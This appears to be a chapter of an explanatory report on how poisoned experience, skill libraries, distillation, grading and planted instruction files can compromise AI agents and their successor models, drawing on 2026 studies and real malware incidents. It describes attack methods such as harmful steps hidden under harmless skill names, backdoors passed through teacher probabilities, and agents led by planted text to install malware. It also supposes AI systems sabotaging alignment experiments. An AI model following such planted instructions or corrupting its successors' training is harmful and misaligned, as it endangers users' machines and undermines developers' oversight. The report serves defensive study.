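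For some false claims, the choice of model makes little difference. If the company gave each of its four agents a different model, all four would still find the stranger's download address in the notes file, with no record of where it came from and no other address to compare it with.

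## What happens when an agent learns from manipulated experience?

So far, the stranger's download address has survived only as text in a file. An agent that learns from its own work can also develop a habit of trusting such addresses. Suppose the coding agent changes the address, sees its tests pass and records the job as a success. Later it reviews its recent successes and writes itself a skill: when a component fails to download, look in the notes file for a new address and use that. Staff who search every file for the stranger's address won't find this skill, because it doesn't contain the address. The skill also makes the agent more likely to use a false address that another stranger sends in.

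### From a record to a rule

An agent can improve in this way while its model's weights stay fixed. The agent program keeps a record of each task, including the request, the agent's actions, their results and the task's outcome. A model reads a batch of these records and distils them into skills, each with a name and a description of when to use it. The program stores the skills in a library. When a new task arrives, the program selects the skills that seem relevant and adds them to the agent's context. That task produces another record, which the model may use to revise old skills or write new ones.

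*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes memories, which record what happened, from skills, which specify how to act. A memory such as "The agent downloaded the component from this address" is true even if the address belongs to an attacker. A skill such as "Use the address in the notes file" is an instruction, and the agent will treat it as part of its own working method. Often nobody has to approve turning a memory into a skill. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing systems generally remove duplicates and admit everything else the model writes.

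Some systems do check that the original task succeeded, but this would not have helped the company, because the coding agent's tests passed.

Three studies from 2026 attacked this learning process. In each, the attacker could influence the records but could not edit the skill library.

### Harmful steps under a harmless name

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillJack*, created 150 records of an agent using everyday applications such as music and payment services. Twenty were harmless. Another 65 contained a harmful action presented as a normal function, for example a backup that sent the user's data to an outsider. The last 65 described the same kinds of action in openly malicious language. They gave all 150 to two systems, SkillX and Anything2Skill, which turn past experience into skills. A single model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, wrote the skills, selected them for later tasks and judged whether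 they were malicious.

The judge flagged 98.5% of the disguised records, but only 11.4% of the skills that SkillX made from them. This comparison exaggerates the drop somewhat, because SkillX split the 65 records into 264 skills, and some of these, such as one for listing the songs in a music library, do no harm by themselves. But 11.4% of 264 is only about 30 skills, so even if each came from a different record, at least half of the records produced no skill that the judge flagged. The skills' harmless-sounding names and descriptions also made the judge less likely to flag them. In a sample of 30 skills, it flagged 36.7% when given only their content and 10.0% when also given their names and descriptions.

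Anything2Skill was more selective. Given the records as documents, it made skills from 41.5% of the disguised ones and none of the openly malicious ones. The judge flagged all of the disguised records but only 44.4% of the skills made from them.

The researchers then tested what happens if someone deletes the poisoned records, using 25 tasks and SkillX.

| How the poisoned material reached the agent | Tasks that triggered the attack |
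|---|---|
| The original record was in the context | 68% |
| The agent selected from the skill library | 40% |
| The same, after deletion of the original records | 32% |

The paper's main figure for persistence, 80%, comes from dividing 32% by 40%, or eight tasks by ten. Deleting the records didn't change the library, so the difference of two tasks may well be due to chance.

"Triggered" also means only that the system selected a skill that the detectors considered a violation. No agent carried out the harmful action on a real service. In a larger test, SkillX selected such a skill for 56.2% of tasks related to the attack and 20.0% of unrelated tasks. But 305 of the 356 skills in its library came from poisoned records, a far higher share than most attackers could expect to achieve. The rate for Anything2Skill was 89.2%, with a library made entirely from poisoned records.

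### Three records in thirty

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, gave the attacker a much smaller share of the material. They tested SkillClaw, which learns from the pooled sessions of many users, and Trace2Skill, which merges lessons from separate models that analyse successes and failures. The attacker, an ordinary user, contributed three of the 30 records in a batch about spreadsheets. Each record made the same harmful step look like the reason a task had succeeded or, in Trace2Skill, made its absence look like the reason a task had failed. The researchers used harmless stand-ins for steps that would have leaked data, deleted files, installed software from the attacker's source or turned off safety checks.

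The harmful step appeared in the finished skill in 546 of 600 trials on SkillClaw (91.0%) and 369 of 600 on Trace2Skill (61.5%). On SkillClaw, the rate ranged from 70% when GPT-5.4 wrote the skills to 100% when DeepSeek-V3.2 did. When the harmful step was turning off safety checks, it appeared in 97.3% of SkillClaw's skills but only 18.7% of Trace2Skill's, probably because leaving a safety check on rarely explains why a spreadsheet task failed.

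Repetition made a large difference, as further trials on SkillClaw showed.

| Attacker's records | Records in the batch | Skills containing the harmful step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 22 of 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 of 5 |

A system that learns from experience should ignore accidents and keep whatever recurs, so two or three strange records that agree are more likely to look like a lesson than one alone. The step's apparent link to success also mattered. With three records, the step got into the skill in all 25 trials when the records tied it to the outcome, but in only eight when they included it without giving it a role.

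Chen and colleagues state that they show only that skills can be poisoned, not that an attack then succeeds at run time. They examined the text of each skill and did not test whether an agent would later select it and carry out the harmful step. They also left SkillClaw's optional quality checks off. Those checks assess the quality of a session or skill rather than who contributed it, so it isn't clear how much they would have helped.

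### Bad lessons from real successes

The attacker in *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) can choose which successes the agent learns from and attach notes explaining them. The attacker can't alter what the agent did or whether it succeeded, and doesn't need to put a harmful step in any record.

One example involves pandas, a programming tool for working with tables. Some tasks require the agent to renumber a table's rows after removing a few of them. The attacker selected records of successful tasks in which renumbering was correct, and the system distilled them into a skill that told the agent to renumber after filtering, grouping or selecting rows. The skill omitted the condition that had made renumbering correct in those records. On a later task that needed the original row numbers, the agent renumbered the rows and gave a wrong answer. It had solved the same task correctly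 without the skill.

The researchers tested this on Trace2Skill and on AutoSkill, another system that learns skills from experience. Besides pandas, they tested whether the agent could tell if one sentence follows from another and if two sentences mean the same thing. They counted an attack as successful when the agent got a question right without the attack but wrong with it, and its wrong answer matched the planted habit.

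| Test | AutoSkill, DeepSeek V4-Flash | Trace2Skill, DeepSeek V4-Flash | AutoSkill, GPT-5.5 | Trace2Skill, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 74% | 71% | 34% | 27% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 18% | 96% | 52% | 17% |
| pandas | 31% | 37% | 40% | 24% |

These rates assume a powerful attacker who selected all 15 records behind each skill. The researchers also left out question types where the habit was irrelevant. Without the attacker's notes, the genuine successes did little to reduce accuracy on the language tests. The full attack on AutoSkill cut accuracy on the sentence-inference test from 94% to 24%, but accuracy was 96% when the researchers removed the notes. A system that ignored explanations attached by outsiders might therefore avoid much of the harm. The notes mattered much less for pandas, where accuracy was about 44% with them and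 45% without.

The same paper raises doubts about how reliable the other two attacks are. Its researchers tried 36 times to reproduce them on Trace2Skill and AutoSkill. The systems rejected the material in 24 cases, kept only part of the harmful behaviour in nine and learned all of it in three. Chen and colleagues' attack failed in all nine attempts on Trace2Skill, where they had reported a 61.5% success rate. This suggests that the result depends heavily on the details, although nine attempts by the developers of a competing attack don't refute 600 trials. When the researchers adapted both attacks to teach the same habits as SkillPoison, the attacks succeeded on Trace2Skill 84% and 94% of the time in the test of whether two sentences mean the same. A habit that is sometimes correct may be easier to teach than one that is plainly harmful.

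All three studies used constructed records or public test questions. They show that the learning process can turn bad material into a skill, but not how often this happens to agents in use.

### Why deletion comes too late

Once a model has distilled a record into a skill, the agent no longer needs the record, so deleting it doesn't remove the skill. In tests reported by *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), deleting a stored record also made no difference, because its content survived in the agent's answers, summaries, plans and caches. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, found that tools for forgetting usually change one copy of a record and leave the others unchanged.

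Existing skills can also influence new ones, because the model often has the skill library in its context when it writes them. *EVOMAL* (2026) describes coding agents that imitate a planted skill, save their own versions under new names and retrieve them for later tasks. Removing the planted skill leaves their versions in place.

Shang and colleagues measured the effect without an attacker, using ordinary bad advice. Their agent learned from 50 computing tasks over five rounds, while its library grew from 35 skills to 179. Its success rate rose to 62.3% in the third round, then fell 12.3 percentage points to 50.0% in the fifth. Removing the eight skills that had caused harm recovered 1.7 points. Removing every skill derived from them too recovered 6.7 points in total, leaving 5.6 unrecovered. In one case, a flawed skill for resolving conflicts between versions of a program had led the agent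 to write two more. After the researchers removed the original, those two caused failures in four of seven related tasks.

An ordinary user couldn't have done the more thorough clean-up, because skill libraries don't record which skills the model had in its context when it wrote a new one. The exact figures are uncertain, since 1.7 points is only two or three attempts out of 150. But the results fall in the order one would expect if skills pass on their flaws.

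### One library, many agents

At the hypothetical company, each agent's skills are private, so only the coding agent picks up the habit of trusting addresses in the notes file. In other systems, agents share what they learn. *SkillClaw* (2026) introduced one such system, which Chen and colleagues attacked. Its users have no contact with each other, and neither do their agents, but the agents all upload records of their sessions. A central program periodically revises the common library and sends the new version to every agent.

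If the central program accepts a poisoned skill, every connected agent receives it with the next update, so the skill doesn't have to survive being passed from agent to agent. Each agent loads it only for tasks that seem to call for it. Even so, someone who contributed three bad spreadsheet records could affect people who have never opened a file or message from that person.

Sharing may also make a bad skill look well supported. Agents that follow it will produce new records, from many honest users, in which the harmful step again comes before a success. Chen and colleagues point out this danger but didn't measure it, because they ran only one round of learning. The test environment in *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) would be suitable for measuring it. The environment resets everything between tasks except the skill library and saves a copy of the library at each step, so any lasting change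 in behaviour must have come through a skill.

### Tracing, checking and withdrawing a skill

Ying and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both want each skill to carry its provenance, including the records behind it. The provenance needs to show who supplied the evidence, not just which program wrote the skill, because a poisoned skill also comes from the owner's own learning system. Chen and colleagues tried a rule that accepted a lesson only if at least three users and three distinct groups of records supported it, with no single source dominating. In a small test, the rule blocked all 25 poisoned skills and accepted the one legitimate lesson they tried. One legitimate lesson is too few to show how much useful learning the rule would prevent, and an attacker with several accounts might get past it.

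Provenance would also make it possible to find whatever was derived from a deleted record. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a commercial product, Zep Agent Skills, in which deleting a record immediately makes every skill that cites it unavailable. This depends on complete citations, and Shang and colleagues found that a flaw can survive in skills that never mention its source. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) records which messages an agent derived from which others, so that it can delete them together. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) aims to repair derived items, including skills, in the right order before the agent can use them again.

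Thorough deletion can destroy a lot of useful material. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) encrypts each memory with a key calculated from the keys of the memories behind it, so destroying one key makes everything derived from it unreadable. If a memory draws on *f* messages and the owner deletes a random share *p* of all messages, the memory survives with a probability of about

(1 − *p*)^*f*.

In the experiments, a typical summary drew on more than a hundred messages, and deleting 1% of the messages erased 74.8% of the memories derived from the full set. A company that used this method to remove one email in a hundred could lose most of what its agents had learned from the other emails.

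It may take less work to check a skill before the agent adopts it. Shang and colleagues tested the format of each new skill, tried it on tasks they had set aside, had a model review it and then checked whether it worked well alongside the others. After five rounds, the agent with these checks solved 72% of its tasks using 37 skills, while the best result without the checks was 62%. On 25 new tasks it solved 44%, compared with 32% for an agent with three handwritten skills. However, the flaws in the skills were accidental in this experiment, and a skill with a backdoor might still pass every check.

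Such trials might catch the pandas habit if some of the tasks needed the original row numbers. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends that skills state when they apply, which is the information the pandas skill had lost. The SkillPoison paper tested no defence, so it isn't known whether either measure would stop the attack.

Ying and colleagues tested two defences, separately and together, on 15 tasks with SkillX. One task still triggered the attack when a model reviewed new skills, and none did when a monitor blocked suspicious actions. With both defences in place, two tasks triggered it, because the review had removed some skills and the system chose others whose actions weren't on the monitor's list. These numbers are very small, but they are a reason to test defences together.

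Chen and colleagues also recommend releasing new skills in stages and keeping old versions, so that an owner can go back to an earlier library. They didn't test this. The owner would need to know when the agent learned the bad lesson, and would lose the good ones it has learned since.

The strictest proposal, from *EVOMAL*, is to quarantine every skill an agent writes, so that the agent can't retrieve it until a curator has signed it with a key the agent can't use. *EVOMAL* includes a proof that quarantined skills stay out of use, but the proof assumes that the curator never approves a bad one. At the company, a curator who read the coding agent's new skill would see sensible advice about failed downloads, and would find the problem only by asking who can write to the notes file.

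## Can a compromise pass into the models that a model helps to build?

The hypothetical company plans to train its agents' successors on records of the agents' work. Suppose staff have already deleted the stranger's download address from the notes file and removed the coding agent's skill for replacing broken addresses. The records still include jobs in which the agent took an address from the notes file and its tests passed. A successor trained on those jobs may do the same even without the note or the skill, because the habit would be in its weights. Staff couldn't find the habit by reading those billions of numbers, the way they could find and delete a line in the notes file.

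### Four ways to shape a successor

Developers often ask an existing model to write training data for a new one, such as solved programming tasks. They may also use distillation, which trains a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher), because the small model is cheaper to run. The student may learn only from the teacher's written answers, or also from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token.

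A model can also grade a new model's answers. In reinforcement learning, the new model attempts each task many times, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If another model gives the scores, it influences what the new model learns without writing any of its answers. Finally, developers use agents to write the code that trains and tests new models, and to run experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that AI systems doing this work could sabotage alignment experiments or poison later training.

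| Route | What a compromised model could alter | What the developers could see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples the new model learns from | The text, if they read it |
| Distillation | The teacher's answers and probabilities | The answers, but hardly ever the probabilities |
| Grades | Which attempts training makes more likely | Scores, and any reasons the grader writes |
| Development work | Data filters, tests, training code and reported results | Code changes, logs and reports |

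Grades are probably the hardest to check by inspection. If a grader slightly favours programs with a certain weakness, each score may look reasonable, and a search of the training text for planted sentences will find none. If a developer uses one model for several of these jobs, a compromised model may also check the data it wrote.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading the training data may not be enough to detect a compromise. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that they called subliminal learning, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests it further. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes everything except correctly formatted numbers. A student model trains only on those numbers and never sees the instruction,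 but it sometimes names the teacher's animal when asked for its favourite.

The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, as Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) note in *Inherited or Learned?*, a study of distillation. One proposed explanation is that making one word more likely inside a model also makes some unrelated words or digits more likely. A teacher with a preference for wolves would then favour certain digits, and a student that learned to favour those digits would also favour wolves more. These accidental links depend on a model's weights, so learning the same digits would not pass the preference to a student with different weights.

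Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They mostly used LoRA, a cheap training method that leaves a model's original weights, *W*₀, as they are and adds a correction:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α* ÷ *r*) × *B* × *A*.

*B* and *A* are narrow tables of numbers that training adjusts. *α* controls the size of the correction, and the rank, *r*, determines how many numbers the two tables contain. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a rank of 8 means adjusting 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

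In one test, a small Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, the figure was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the student having the same standing instructions in training and testing. At rank 32, removing the instructions for the test reduced the figure from 50.4% to 12.9%. Llama 3.1 didn't show the effect.

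If these results hold more widely, subliminal learning is an unreliable way to plant anything in a new model, especially when the developer trains all its weights. But the results don't prove that the effect needs LoRA. Cloud and colleagues also found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the service's training method.

Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect between agents in conversation, without any retraining. According to *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), they showed that subliminal prompting can spread biases from agent to agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues contrast this influence, which neither agent has to notice, with their own mind viruses, which spread by open persuasion. Such a bias exists only in the agents' contexts and in whatever they save, but it could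 reach a later model's weights if developers trained that model on the conversations.

### Do backdoors survive distillation?

A backdoor should be harder to pass on than a general preference, because the student model may never encounter the condition that sets it off. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested six versions of Llama 2, each with a different backdoor that made it answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. They distilled each version into a clean Llama 2 model, using a popular set of ordinary instructions. The triggers worked 10.3% to 93.3% of the time on the teachers, but at most 5.7% of the time on the students. In three of the six cases, the student gave no more harmful answers with the trigger than without it.

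The backdoors failed to pass because their designers had chosen rare triggers to avoid discovery. The distillation data hardly ever contained these triggers, so the students did not learn to respond to them. De Muri and colleagues then tested an attacker who guessed which data a developer would use for distillation and built the trigger from words that were each common in that data but rarely appeared together. This backdoor worked on students up to about 60% of the time, while most students of a clean teacher gave harmful answers about 10% of the time.

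The backdoor could also pass to the student when the developer used different data from what the attacker had expected. The teacher's written answers rarely showed any sign of it, because the student learned it from the teacher's probabilities. Training a student only on written answers would therefore probably be safer against this attack, although the experiment doesn't establish that.

### When the poison is in the data

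Sumit and colleagues studied students whose training data did contain the trigger, as it might if a developer collects prompts from places where an attacker can post. Their backdoor made a model refuse ordinary requests that contained a meaningless two-letter string. They planted the backdoor in teachers from three model families and distilled each teacher into a smaller model of the same family, using 3,000 prompts. The string appeared in 150 of them, either at the end or between two randomly chosen words.

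They also tried six other two-letter strings, to find out whether the models responded to the trigger or to anything odd.

| Family | Position of the string | Teacher refuses: trigger | Teacher refuses: other strings | Student refuses: trigger | Student refuses: other strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Random | 96% | 51% | 16% | 19% |
| Llama | Random | 100% | 38% | 47% | 28% |
| Gemma | Random | 100% | 14% | 79% | 26% |
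| Qwen | End | 100% | 99% | 95% | 44% |
| Llama | End | 100% | 71% | 97% | 6% |
| Gemma | End | 100% | 13% | 97% | 17% |

The researchers measured how precisely a model recognised its trigger as

selectivity = refusals with the trigger − average refusals with the other strings.

When the string was at the end, the Llama teachers had a selectivity of only 29 percentage points, but their students had 91. The students must have learned the extra selectivity from something other than their teachers.

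To find out where the refusals came from, Sumit and colleagues trained more students on the same prompts without a teacher. These students learned from human-written answers to the clean prompts and from the fixed refusal on the other 150. When the string came at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma students still refused 87% to 93% of the time. In those families, replacing a compromised teacher with a clean one would have helped very little unless someone also removed the poisoned examples.

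The smallest student, a Qwen model with half a billion weights, did need the teacher. It refused about 10% of the time without a teacher, 62% after training on the teacher's written answers and 95% when it also learned from the teacher's probabilities. The poisoned examples were identical with and without the teacher's text, so the rise from 10% to 62% came from the 2,850 clean answers. The researchers suggest that another model's style is easier for a student to imitate than human writing, which may leave the student more capacity to learn the few poisoned examples. This is a simpler explanation than subliminal learning, which the result resembles.

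Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, found that poisoned data could also give an image-recognition student model a backdoor even when its teacher was clean. Developers cannot count on diluting bad examples in a larger dataset, because Souly and colleagues (2025, cited by Sumit and colleagues) found that the success of poisoning depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data.

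### Further training and poisoned feedback

In distillation, the student model starts with its own weights, so a backdoor can reach it only through the teacher's output or the data. If a developer instead continues to train the compromised model, the backdoor is already in the weights. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that backdoors can persist through safety training, which is meant to remove harmful behaviour. One of the six backdoors in De Muri and colleagues' study followed the Hubinger design, and distillation reduced its success rate from 21.0% to 5.7%. A successor built on an old model's weights is therefore probably at greater risk than one trained only on the old model's answers.

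Rando and Tramèr had planted the most effective of the six backdoors with a different attack, which corrupted the human feedback used in training. Its trigger worked 93.3% of the time, but the model also gave harmful answers 12.7% of the time without the trigger, which made it easy to catch. Models can now supply this kind of feedback in place of people. The result shows that corrupted feedback can plant a backdoor, but not that a compromised grader would, by itself, produce the pattern of corrupt judgements needed to plant one.

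All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and a backdoor that produces a fixed refusal is easy for a model to learn and easy to detect. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which conditions matter than of how often a backdoor would pass between widely used models.

### Thompson's compiler

Software developers have faced a similar problem for decades. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an attack on a compiler. Compilers are usually written in the language they compile, so developers use the existing compiler to build the next version from its source code.

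Suppose an attacker changes a compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password that lets the attacker in. The login program's own source looks normal, but anyone who reads the compiler's source will find the change. The attacker therefore makes a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it adds both changes to the result.

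The attacker builds this compiler once and then restores the original source, so all the source code is clean but the runnable compiler isn't. When developers use it to build the next version, it adds both changes again, and that version will do the same to its successor. Reading the source will never reveal the attack. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not create entirely themselves.

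Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier compare compromised AI with Thompson's attack in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, a 2025 essay on the site Schneier on Security. They argue that poisoned states produce poisoned outputs, which poison later states, and that each phase of training compounds earlier compromises. The comparison holds in one important respect, because a developer can find nothing wrong in the training code and still produce a compromised model if an older model supplied bad data or grades. Inspecting the new model is also difficult, since weights are even harder to read than a compiled program.

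Unlike Thompson's compiler, though, models don't copy an attack perfectly every time. Raghavan and Schneier state that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) preserves backdoors. It can, but most of De Muri and colleagues' backdoors didn't survive distillation into a different model. The effect of imperfect copying grows with each generation of models, as it does with each hop between agents.

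Thompson's attack also includes a part whose only job is to recognise a compiler and reproduce the attack. None of the backdoors in these experiments had such a part. A student learned to refuse a request because its training contained that behaviour, and it would do nothing special to pass the behaviour on when it helped to train another model. A capable agent could in principle follow an instruction to corrupt its successors, but it would have to do so through data, grades or code that other people and programs also handle.

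Compilers are easier to check than models, however. In 2005, David Wheeler described how to expose Thompson's attack with a second, unrelated compiler. A developer uses the second compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If nobody has tampered with the suspect compiler, the final file should match it exactly. This test doesn't work for models, because two training runs normally produce different weights even when nobody has tampered with either.

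### How much of the work models do

A compromised model can do more damage to its successors if developers give it more of the work of building them. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Claude also reviews every proposed change, and a Claude judge decides whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. In one safety project, agents proposed and ran all the experiments, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

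Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a broader measure that Anthropic published in September. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude doesn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* adds that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August.

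Anthropic produced these figures from its internal records. A model's share of the code also doesn't measure its influence, since one changed line in a data filter could matter more than thousands of lines elsewhere.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* ("Anthropic almost doubles the pace of its models' development") reports that METR found the company's models improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but found that staff used the models mainly as assistants. The study is only partly independent evidence for the public, because Anthropic removed most of the material that METR considered most useful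 for supporting its conclusions.

There is no publicly known case of a planted compromise passing from one production model to a later one, but this offers limited reassurance. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that public information on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Outsiders seldom know which model wrote or graded another's training data, so they would struggle to trace a fault between them. Anthropic also raises the possibility that misalignment nobody planted could compound as models build their successors. It could spread by the same four routes.

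### Checks on a new model

A developer can start by recording the provenance of each training example. Ma argues that the integrity and provenance of distillation data are part of the security boundary even when the developer trusts the teacher. Provenance records are useful partly because they don't require anyone to recognise a bad example. If the company learns that its coding agent was compromised in March, it can leave out everything the agent wrote or graded from then on. But a record of who wrote an example doesn't show whether it is poisoned, and in Sumit and colleagues' experiment many of the harmful examples could have come from human-written prompts.

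The model that evaluates a new model should not share an origin with the models that helped build it. Raghavan and Schneier argue that AI systems can't verify their own integrity because the check relies on the same corrupted mechanisms. Anthropic's automated reviewer catches real mistakes, and the company estimates that it would have found about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. This is evidence about ordinary bugs, not about flaws that a compromised Claude might insert and then overlook. A model from another company would be less likely to share a planted flaw, although models from different companies still make many of the same errors.

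Sumit and colleagues recommend that an audit compare the teacher and student on the same inputs, try the trigger in several positions, and include a student trained without the teacher. Position matters because their Gemma teachers responded to the trigger anywhere, while students that had learned it at the end of a request responded only there. An auditor who tried it only in the middle would have wrongly cleared those students. These checks work only if the auditor already knows or suspects what the trigger is.

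Human evaluators can also come from outside the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that American law require testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, and limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build their successors without people. Amodei runs Anthropic, which has begun working with embedded evaluators. Ghaffary reports that the company plans to give them access comparable to its employees'. The evaluators could then examine training records and grading systems, which someone testing only the finished model does not see.

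Reproducible training means keeping the data, code and settings so that someone else can repeat the run. Repeating the run would expose a model that somebody altered after training, or one that doesn't match its records, but not poisoned data, because the second run would learn from the same data. Results also vary by chance. When Sumit and colleagues trained several students from one teacher, changing only the order of training and which prompts contained the string, selectivity typically varied by one to nine percentage points. Repeating the run with one ingredient changed would reveal more, as when they removed the teacher, but for a leading model that could be extremely expensive.

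In a staged release, a developer first gives a new model to a few users and watches for problems. This works well for faults that appear often. If ordinary use sets off a backdoor once in a million requests, a trial of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of triggering it, and even a trial of a million requests has about a 63% chance. An attacker who controls the trigger can wait until everyone has the model.

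The developer can then roll back to an earlier model if it kept one and knows when the compromise began. Rolling back doesn't repair other models that learned from the compromised one, so the developer also needs the lineage records to find them.

The last safeguard is human approval, which is becoming harder to apply to everything a model produces. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* ("Anthropic has cut junior specialists among technical staff from 27% to 9%", 2026), on the Russian site iXBT, describes an internal study that Anthropic published in October. In some teams, reading all the output from staff's interactive sessions with Claude could take more than half the working week. Automated monitoring reduces the load, but people then review only a tiny part of it. According to Mint, one of Anthropic's systems flags about 100,000 transcripts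 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person.

People can still approve a small number of important decisions, such as which data goes into a training run, which model does the grading and whether to release the result. The hypothetical company's staff couldn't read every record of the coding agent's work, but before training its successor, they could leave out of the training data every job in which the agent used an address from the notes file.

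## What have real incidents shown?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the attack and knew where to look for its effects. Real incidents are messier and often poorly documented, but they show what attackers try and what happens when nobody has prepared for an attack.

Real incidents have different causes, so they support different conclusions. If an outsider plants text and an agent follows it, the incident is evidence about prompt injection. If ordinary malware hides in a coding assistant's settings, the model may not have made any mistake. If agents break into a company without an outsider steering them, the incident may show how agents influence each other, but not how easily an attacker could influence them.

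### Text planted by an outsider

In autumn 2026, the security company Forever Security found a malicious instruction file in the Downloads folder of a customer's machine. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions for coding agents to install malware and send out access tokens, which a thief can use to get into an account without its password. Forever Security stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage, and its researchers later reproduced it on Codex and Claude Code. They suspect that a compromised website put the file on the machine, but couldn't confirm it.

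The malware was apparently two years old and came from an unrelated campaign, so the attackers needed only a new way to install it. The researchers say there is no bug for OpenAI or Anthropic to fix, because the agents are supposed to follow such files. The case shows that attackers use planted instructions outside the laboratory, but it involved one machine, and the only account comes from the company that stopped the attack.

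An attack of this kind can be too fast for a person to interrupt. FixVibeCode's *Your AI Coding Agent Downloaded Malware and You Let It* relays a case from the security company Field Effect, in which content in a code repository led an agent to download and run a program that steals passwords. The theft happened less than two minutes after the first download. The account is second-hand, so the details are less certain.

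Attackers can also target the agents meant to detect them. Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point describes one such case in Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* ("A sentence hidden in an email is enough to manipulate an AI"). A business used agents to search its security logs for signs of an attack. Attackers planted text in the data that the agents read, and the attackers' activity went unnoticed. Merveille did not name the business, so his account is hard to check.

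In each of these cases, the planted text affected the agent that read it, but there is no sign that it passed to a second agent. These cases support the first step of the hypothetical company's story, in which a stranger's words influence an agent, but not the later steps.

### Instructions to install packages that did not exist

Programmers install much of their software as packages, which they download by name from public registries such as PyPI and npm. Anyone can claim an unregistered name and publish whatever they like under it.

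Many companies now publish files that explain their websites to AI agents. Mugglehead's *Faulty website documentation could trick artificial intelligence agents into installing malware* reports that the security researcher Alon Hertz examined 8,265 of these files on 6,214 domains belonging to large companies. On 120 sites, the files referred to packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The Bosnian news site Mondo reports 227 commands with such references.

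The researchers registered a few of the names and published harmless code that contacted their server when it ran. According to Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, the first contact came within an hour, from inside a Fortune 500 company. Mondo adds that a few dozen more followed, from other large companies and from startups, and that the agents installing the code included Claude, Codex and Hermes.

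The companies had published the mistakes in their own documentation, so a filter that looks for malicious text would have found none. An attacker only had to claim a package name and wait for an agent to install the package. One company's documentation could therefore lead another company's agent to run a stranger's code. This would also be hard to detect, because to security software it would look like a programmer installing a package from a well-known registry.

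At least one real attacker seems to have exploited an unregistered package name. The documentation of Clerk, a software company, contained a command for a package that nobody had registered, and someone later claimed the name and used it to distribute malware. Clerk has since fixed the problem, but it isn't known whether anyone's machine was infected. The researchers' own test showed that agents will install such packages, but it couldn't measure how often, because agents that read the files and installed nothing sent no signal.

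Models can also create security gaps. Forkast reports that Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security found a package name that a model had invented and that AI-written instructions had spread to 237 code projects without an attacker's involvement. Anyone who claimed the name could have reached any project whose users or agents followed those instructions.

### Ordinary malware that uses coding assistants

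The largest incidents by number of packages were worms, which are malware that copies itself from one place to another. SC Media, summarising a roundup by the OWASP Generative AI Security Project, describes two waves in May and June 2026, known as Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma. The first compromised more than 170 packages with over 518 million downloads in total, a figure that reflects the packages' popularity rather than the number of machines infected. OpenAI replaced its security certificates after the worm affected two employees' devices and stole a limited number of credentials. The second wave put malicious code into 32 packages from the software company Red Hat and led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft repositories.

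The malware used configuration files for three coding assistants, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor. Tenable, a security company, describes malware that looks for several such assistants on a machine and adds itself to the settings of each one it finds. It then runs whenever the developer starts a new session. A developer's blog post about Mini Shai-Hulud, *I handed Claude Code the keys*, points out that deleting the infected package leaves these settings in place, so the malware can return the next time someone opens the project.

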